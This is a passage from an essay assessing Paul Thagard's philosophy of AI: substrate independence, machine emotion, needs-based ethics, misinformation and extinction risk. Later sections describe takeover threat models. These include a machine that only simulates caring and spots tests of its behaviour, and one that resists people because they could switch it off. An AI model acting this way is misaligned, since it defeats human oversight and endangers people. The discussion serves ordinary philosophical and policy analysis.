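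The harder question about dogs is which emotions they have. The dogs that pulled on the lead when their owners interacted with a fake dog behaved much as a jealous person might. But Kajić and colleagues hold that jealousy depends more than anger and sadness do on concepts and on the language of a particular culture. A dog has no words for fidelity or betrayal to bind into the pattern, but it can bind the sight of a rival, the loss of attention it wanted and its own bodily agitation. On this theory, a dog could feel something close to jealousy that involves fewer thoughts than human jealousy does.

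### Does the material matter?

In his account of fish, Thagard emphasizes what neurons do over where they are in the brain. Functionalists go further and say that neurons are not necessary. They define pain by its role, as whatever state typically results from injury and leads to wincing, distress and attempts to escape. On this view, a silicon system with such a state would be in pain. Thagard prefers the term "substrate independence" for the claim that thinking does not depend on any particular physical material. Its defenders point out that people and octopuses can both see despite having very different brains, and that the same word processor runs on different makes of computer.

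In 2022, Thagard attacked substrate independence with an argument about energy:

1. Any real system depends on energy to process information.
2. How it gets and uses that energy depends on what it is made of.
3. So the way it processes information depends on what it is made of.
4. So the claim of substrate independence is wrong.

For the first premise, he points out that the brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy. He also accepts the theory that our ancestors could support bigger brains only after they learned to cook, because cooked food is easier to digest. For the second, he compares computers with the brain, which runs on glucose and uses about 20 watts. By one estimate he cites, an artificial network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on ordinary computers, which is as much as a nuclear power plant produces and 25 million times as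 much as the brain uses.

Thagard admits that the argument is not strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. He says that A depends on B if changes in B cause important changes in A, so whether the argument works depends on which changes count as important. Because they are made of different materials, an abacus and a pocket calculator need different amounts of time and energy to multiply 7 by 8, but both give 56. A functionalist can therefore accept both premises and still maintain that the material doesn't affect whether something has a mind, just as it doesn't affect the answer.

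Thagard replies that speed matters to minds. An animal that takes ten minutes to recognize a predator will not survive to benefit. This counts against the idea that a mind could run on any material, including the neural network made of toilet paper that Thagard considers and dismisses. But functionalists can make speed part of the functional role, which would still allow any material that is fast enough, including silicon, since chips switch far faster than neurons fire.

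Some of Thagard's evidence helps the functionalists. IBM's TrueNorth chip, whose design imitates the brain, runs a million artificial neurons on 70 milliwatts. At that rate, 86 billion of them, about the number in a human brain, would need about 6 kilowatts. The comparison is rough because these artificial neurons are much simpler than real ones, but 6 kilowatts is a tiny fraction of half a gigawatt, and both figures are for silicon. Much of the saving must therefore come from how the parts are organized, which is what functionalists think is important.

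The philosopher David Chalmers supports substrate independence by imagining that surgeons gradually replace your neurons with silicon parts, each of which affects its neighbours just as the original did. You would behave as before and still say you were conscious. Thagard objects that the parts would not fit in the skull, keep time with the remaining neurons or run on the same fuel. He compares them to artificial hearts, which surgeons still use only as temporary replacements, although a patient first received the Jarvik model in 1982. But the problems with artificial hearts don't show that only muscle can pump blood. Chalmers is asking what would follow if the replacement worked, and that doesn't depend on how hard it would be to engineer.

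In *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?*, an article on whether consciousness is independent of its substrate, Poczobut presents Chalmers's view alongside Thagard's remark that simulated thinking may lack consciousness, "just as simulations of ocean waves are not wet". A simulated calculator, however, really does calculate, and facts about energy cannot settle whether feeling is more like wetness or calculation.

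Thagard concludes only that substrate independence fails in important real cases, though not all, and that we cannot assume computers will reproduce human thought processes. His argument supports this conclusion. Functionalism does not imply that ChatGPT has feelings. Many functionalists think that a system's internal organization matters as well as its behaviour, and ChatGPT's organization is very different from a brain's.

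By 2025 Thagard was more open to machine consciousness. According to Closer to Truth, he thinks generative models have mechanisms similar to ours that might enable some degree of consciousness. In the 2026 draft, he again allows that AI might become conscious. If a silicon machine could be conscious, then consciousness would not require neurons, and the functionalists would be right about the main point.

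### Should machines be mothers?

Thagard is less accommodating about emotion, as his dispute with Geoffrey Hinton shows. Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind ChatGPT, expects AI to become much more intelligent than people and to seek more control. He doubts that we could keep such machines submissive, and in August 2025 he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" instead (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). His model is a mother with her baby, the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, quotes his view of the alternative: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." She also asks whether people have a maternal instinct at all.

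According to TechCentral.ie's summary, Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemical, physiological and neural mechanisms that computers lack. This fits his theory of emotion, in which a mother's love binds her baby's cry and her judgement of what the baby needs with changes in her own body, including its hormones. A chatbot can produce soothing words but has no bodily reaction to bind with them. At best it simulates caring, which doesn't guarantee how it will behave when its incentives change.

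Parental care depends on more than biochemistry. Some parents with normal hormones neglect their children, and adoptive parents care for theirs without the hormonal changes of pregnancy. Hinton needs a machine that reliably puts people's welfare first, even when it could gain by doing otherwise. Whether it also has warm feelings matters less for our safety. To rule out such a machine, Thagard would have to show that only something with a body like ours could have such a stable goal, and neither his theory of emotion nor his argument about energy shows this.

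Thagard is still right to worry that a machine might only simulate caring. A machine may look after people because their welfare is its goal, or because its training rewarded it for appearing to care. In either case, it would behave kindly as long as kindness benefited it. To tell the difference, we would have to observe the machine when it would benefit from neglecting people and had no sign that anyone was checking, but a very intelligent machine might recognize the test. Hinton's proposal does not solve this problem, so it is understandable that Thagard would rather rely on regulation than on a machine's affection.

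In the 2026 draft, Thagard says one benefit of machines' lack of emotion is that they avoid motivated reasoning, the human tendency to believe what suits our goals. But he warns of "superintelligent entities that are incapable of caring about people". On his theory, consciousness would not remove that danger, because a machine could perhaps have experiences through representation, binding, coherence and competition and still lack the bodily reactions that he thinks caring requires.

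## Needs, misinformation and the risks of AI

A machine that cannot care about people might leave them without things they need. Thagard bases the ethics of *Bots and Beasts* on vital needs, which are what people must have to live and flourish. He judges acts, policies and AI by how far they satisfy those needs.

### Needs and wants

A want is anything a person desires, while a need is something whose absence harms her, whether or not she desires it. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes may need insulin without wanting it, and a smoker wants cigarettes that he would be healthier without. We can therefore investigate needs by looking at what happens to people who go without.

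Thagard relies on the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci for his account of psychological needs, citing their *Self-Determination Theory* (2017) in *Notes for Chapter 1*. They identify three needs: competence (being able to do things well), relatedness (close ties with other people), and autonomy (acting by one's own choice).

In the 2026 draft, Thagard sees threats to all three needs. Companies have laid off hundreds of customer service agents and replaced them with chatbots, so the agents lose a source of competence as well as a wage. AI girlfriends and similar programs draw lonely people further from human company. Disinformation, autonomous weapons and evil leaders who use AI to make decisions threaten autonomy.

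AI girlfriends show why the difference between needs and wants matters. A lonely man may want to talk to one every evening, and the company that sells it can truthfully say it gives him what he wants. Thagard objects that the man needs something else. This is a claim about consequences, so it could be wrong, for instance if the conversations gave shy people the confidence to make friends. To test it, someone would have to follow lonely people with and without such a program for a year or so and see who ended up less isolated.

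A harder problem is that needs conflict. Suppose a hospital can treat more patients if software replaces its clerks. The patients need treatment and the clerks need competence, and no policy fully satisfies both. Thagard's general answer to such conflicts comes from his theory of coherence. In *Coherence in Thought and Action*, he argued that we should make moral judgements much as we judge theories, by finding the beliefs and goals that fit together best.

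This describes a weighing process without specifying how much each consideration should count, which was also the problem with the report cards. Some cases are easy. Survival usually comes first, because people must be alive to benefit from competence. But the list of three needs doesn't determine how much autonomy a society should give up for closer relationships.

### Animals and machines

Animals also have needs, and Thagard thinks many of them feel pain. A pig needs food, room to move and freedom from injury, and it suffers without them, which gives us a reason to treat it well. It doesn't need a career or a vote, so treating it well doesn't mean treating it like a person.

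A computer also stops working without electricity. But if it feels nothing, as Thagard believes of current computers, switching it off is not bad for it.

Thagard accepts that this could change in the remote future. A model with consciousness, emotions and moral reasoning could argue that it should be as free to act as people are, and might even demand the right to vote. He points out that such a model could copy itself to produce an unlimited number of voters.

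Copying would cause trouble well before any election, because if a million copies each had needs, a policy that satisfied the most needs might put the copies ahead of people. Insects may already raise the same problem. Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) note in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that insects are sentient. If a bee counted for a thousandth as much as a person, a hive of 50,000 bees would count for as much as 50 people. Thagard could answer that people have more needs than bees, and more important ones, but giving people more weight only increases the number of bees it takes to outweigh them. Anyone who bases ethics on needs has to decide whether many small needs can together outweigh one large one.

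### From principles to a ban on weapons

In the last chapter of *Bots and Beasts*, Thagard recommends policies to make AI serve human needs. He also sorts principles others have proposed for AI under four values: beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. In *Supplement to Bots and Beasts, ch. 8*, Thagard (2020) sorts 68 principles from eight sources, including the European Commission, Google, IBM and Microsoft. By his count, 42 concern avoiding harm and 36 concern doing good, but only 15 concern justice and 14 autonomy. Some fall under more than one value.

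Counting principles is a crude measure, since one firm commitment to autonomy could matter more than ten vague ones to benefiting humanity. The imbalance is still awkward for the companies if autonomy is a vital need. A company gives up little by promising its customers benefits, but respecting their autonomy may mean collecting less information about them.

In the draft, Thagard wants designers to choose reliable training data, disclose more about the models' sources and check the models' output for bias. He also wants international agreements, perhaps through the United Nations, to limit the military uses of AI.

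Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are a good test of the needs-based approach. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on "killer robots". The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best argument against a ban. As *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* summarizes it, human soldiers commit war crimes alarmingly often, so we should ask only that autonomous weapons behave better than the average soldier.

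If we judge policies by needs, Arkin's question is the right one to ask about a single battle. Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians in a battle and autonomous weapons would kill eight. Over ten battles, the weapons would spare 20 people. But governments may fight more readily when they aren't risking their own soldiers. If using the weapons led to 15 battles instead of ten, they would kill 120 civilians, whereas soldiers would have killed 100 in the ten battles.

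These numbers are invented, but they show that better conduct in battle does not settle the matter. Thagard's fear that AI models in rival countries could miscalculate and start a nuclear war adds to the case for limits, because one such war would kill far more civilians than better conduct could save. The argument is weaker against purely defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, and an agreement could reasonably treat them differently.

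### Correcting misinformation

People can also die because of falsehoods, as when they refuse a vaccine because of a rumour. In *Falsehoods Fly*, Thagard (2024) examines misinformation about COVID-19, climate change, conspiracy theories, inequality and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Misinformation is false, inaccurate or misleading information, and it becomes disinformation when the people who spread it know it is false.

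His AIMS theory covers how people acquire information, make inferences from it, store it in memory and spread it. When all goes well, people acquire information by careful observation or experiment, draw conclusions from the evidence, and evaluate what they store and pass on. Misinformation results when they make things up or observe badly, or when motivated reasoning leads them to believe, remember and repeat what suits them.

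Thagard recommends correcting misinformation in three steps: recognize the falsehood, use what we know about biases and fallacies to explain how it arose, and replace the false belief. One of his examples is a social media post reporting that a friend got a blood clot after a COVID-19 vaccination. The report may be true, but he considers it misleading if it suggests that the vaccines are dangerous. The writer might have generalized from one case and assumed that the injection caused the clot because it came first. Correcting the mistake would mean comparing how often clots occur in people with and without the vaccine, and weighing any extra risk against the risk from the disease.

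The philosopher Eric Winsberg (2024), in a hostile review of *Falsehoods Fly*, uses the same example against Thagard. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine did carry a risk of clots, and US health officials preferred the alternatives after comparing them, so the friend's clot could have been useful news to someone choosing between vaccines. Winsberg adds that the balance of risks depends on a person's age and previous infections.

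Winsberg objects more strongly to Thagard's treatment of the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Thagard held that only motivated reasoning could explain continued belief in a leak after a 2022 paper in *Science* traced the earliest known cases to the area around a Wuhan market. Winsberg cites a 2018 grant proposal for coronavirus research involving the Wuhan laboratory and a later statistical critique of the market paper, though he admits that neither proves a leak.

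If informed people can still disagree about the evidence, then Thagard moved too quickly to explaining why people held a false belief, before he had shown that it was false. Explaining a belief by people's motives is tempting because it seems to excuse us from examining their reasons.

The mistake matters more when someone has the power to act on it. Winsberg quotes Thagard's regret that Twitter ended its policy on COVID-19 misinformation, under which it had suspended more than 11,000 accounts. He also quotes Thagard's suggestion that for some groups "abolition is probably the best hope". Censorship restricts autonomy, so by Thagard's own standard its benefit must be large enough to justify it. That benefit is easier to show for censoring an invented cure that poisons people than for censoring a disputed theory about a laboratory.

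### Chatbots as a cause and a cure

AI alters each of the four processes. Models acquire information from the Web, including jokes. In 2024, Google's AI told people to eat rocks, and Thagard presumes the advice came from the satirical site *The Onion*. Models have no motives to distort their inferences, but they also lack the goal of being accurate. They spread their errors to millions of users, and other models may train on their output, which can make later answers worse and less varied.

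People also use AI to deceive. Companies add safeguards, but Thagard thinks users will always find a way around them. Sometimes the safeguards fail without much effort from users. In July 2025, xAI's Grok posted a tirade on X that praised Hitler and recommended a second Holocaust.

The same technology can correct false beliefs. In *Notes for Chapter 1*, Thagard cites as evidence a 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing, and a version of GPT-4 then argued with them about that evidence. Belief in the theories fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months.

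This is good support for the last of Thagard's three steps, and it counters the idea that conspiracy theorists never listen. The chatbot answered each person's own reasons, which few friends or fact-checkers have the knowledge or patience to do. But the researchers had told it to argue against the theories. Even early models could write propaganda that people found persuasive, as Thagard notes, so someone with the opposite aim could presumably use a chatbot to strengthen the same beliefs.

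### Neither doomer nor boomer

Thagard describes himself as neither a "doomer", who thinks AI will inevitably destroy humanity, nor a "boomer", who expects overwhelming benefits. He expects AI to improve medicine, education and the response to climate change, but he also thinks it is becoming capable of great harm. He believes people and their governments can still choose between these outcomes.

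Thagard takes seriously the environmental damage from AI's energy demand and the risk that a machine's miscalculation starts a nuclear war. He considers both much more plausible than a takeover that leaves people alive only as slaves, and he calls enslavement and extinction "far-fetched".

We should not ignore a danger just because it is less plausible than another. Suppose a war has a one in 20 chance of happening and would kill 100 million people, while extinction has a one in 1,000 chance and would kill all eight billion of us. Expected deaths are 5 million from the war and 8 million from extinction. Thagard could object, as he does to Bayesians, that nobody knows these probabilities. He would be right, but governments still could not use a ranking by plausibility alone to decide how much effort each danger deserves. For that they need at least a rough idea of how far-fetched extinction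 is.

### How extinction might happen

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI more intelligent than people would almost certainly wipe us out. Skeptic magazine quotes Yudkowsky as saying that, in anything like current circumstances, this is "the obvious thing that would happen".

In Psychology Today's *Why AI Won't (Plausibly) Kill Everyone*, a reply to the book, the argument has five steps:

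1. Research produces superintelligence, meaning computers more intelligent than any human.
2. These computers develop goals of their own.
3. The goals become too complicated for people to understand, predict or control.
4. The computers come to want a world without people, because people contribute nothing to their goals.
5. They succeed in killing everyone, perhaps with viruses, new toxins or fusion reactions that overheat the planet.

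Thagard writes a blog for Psychology Today, and the post fits what he says in the draft. But the website Briefly summarizes the post without naming its author, so it would be rash to attribute the argument to him.

The writer put the scenario to ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and Gemini, and all four chose the fourth step as the least plausible. Their agreement is weak evidence, because their developers train them on much of the same text and they are therefore likely to share errors. The developers may also train the models to reassure us. Thagard suspects that human trainers taught ChatGPT to be modest about its understanding so that it wouldn't scare users.

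Still, dividing the argument into steps is a sensible way to test it, because the whole scenario can't be more likely than its least likely step. If the fourth step had a 1 in 20 chance once the first three had happened, and each of the others had an even chance, the probability of all five would be 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/20 × 1/2, or about 0.3%.

This calculation is reliable only if the list of steps is right, and people could die even if the fourth step never happens. Émile Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, compares us to ants on a building site. The builders want houses and the ants are in the way, even though the builders don't hate ants or wish for a world without them. Torres was answering the science writer Michael Shermer, who had argued that a machine without emotions would pose no such threat, but the comparison applies equally well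 here. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* says more bluntly that our bodies contain atoms a machine could use for something else.

So the fourth step can be the much weaker claim that the computers pursue goals that use up what people need to survive, and that they don't care enough about people to stop. If this claim had a 50% chance of being true, the probability of extinction in the example would rise from 0.3% to about 3%. A machine that doesn't dislike people might also have a reason to act against us, since we could switch it off or build a rival to it.

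The ant analogy does not show that humans would go extinct, because builders destroy colonies without wiping out ants. Habitat loss is a better comparison, because people have driven whole species extinct by clearing forests for farms, usually without wanting to. But clearing those forests took many people a long time, and the species living there could not negotiate, sue or cut off the farmers' fuel. Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that a superintelligence could overcome human resistance, and that we would fail to give it any lasting concern for us.

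Thagard's own views make it hard for him to dismiss the weaker step. His theory of emotion gives him reason to doubt that machines will hate us, but also to doubt that they will care about us, which is why he rejected Hinton's idea of maternal machines. He has also warned of the indifference that Torres fears. He can reasonably reject Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty about extinction, but the absence of malice is not enough to show that extinction is far-fetched.

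### The case for regulation

Despite its doubts about extinction, the Psychology Today post treats AI safety as a serious problem for governments, as Thagard does. Thagard promises a new theory of government regulation in *Boom or Doom?*, but the draft already contains a good reason to want regulation. In March 2023, more than 33,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training powerful AI systems, but the companies carried on at full speed.

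As Thagard says, greed for money and power explains some of this, but a well-meaning company would have faced much the same choice. If it had paused alone, its rivals would have overtaken it, and the public would have been little safer. A rule that binds every company removes this excuse, because no company falls behind its rivals by obeying it.

Libertarians would reply that governments have no right to interfere with what people and companies do with AI. On a needs-based view, their freedom is not absolute, because selling a product can threaten another person's life or autonomy. By the same reasoning, regulators would have to show that a rule protects needs better than leaving people alone.

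A more difficult objection is that governments are themselves responsible for several of the dangers Thagard finds plausible, including automated war and the use of AI by evil leaders. A national law that controls companies may not restrict the army that buys from them. Thagard intends international agreements to fill this gap, but they depend on the consent of the governments they would restrain.

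Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher ("The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", The Next Web, August 2026). By contrast, the safety commitments that leading American AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 were voluntary, which left them freer to carry on as they had after that year's open letter.
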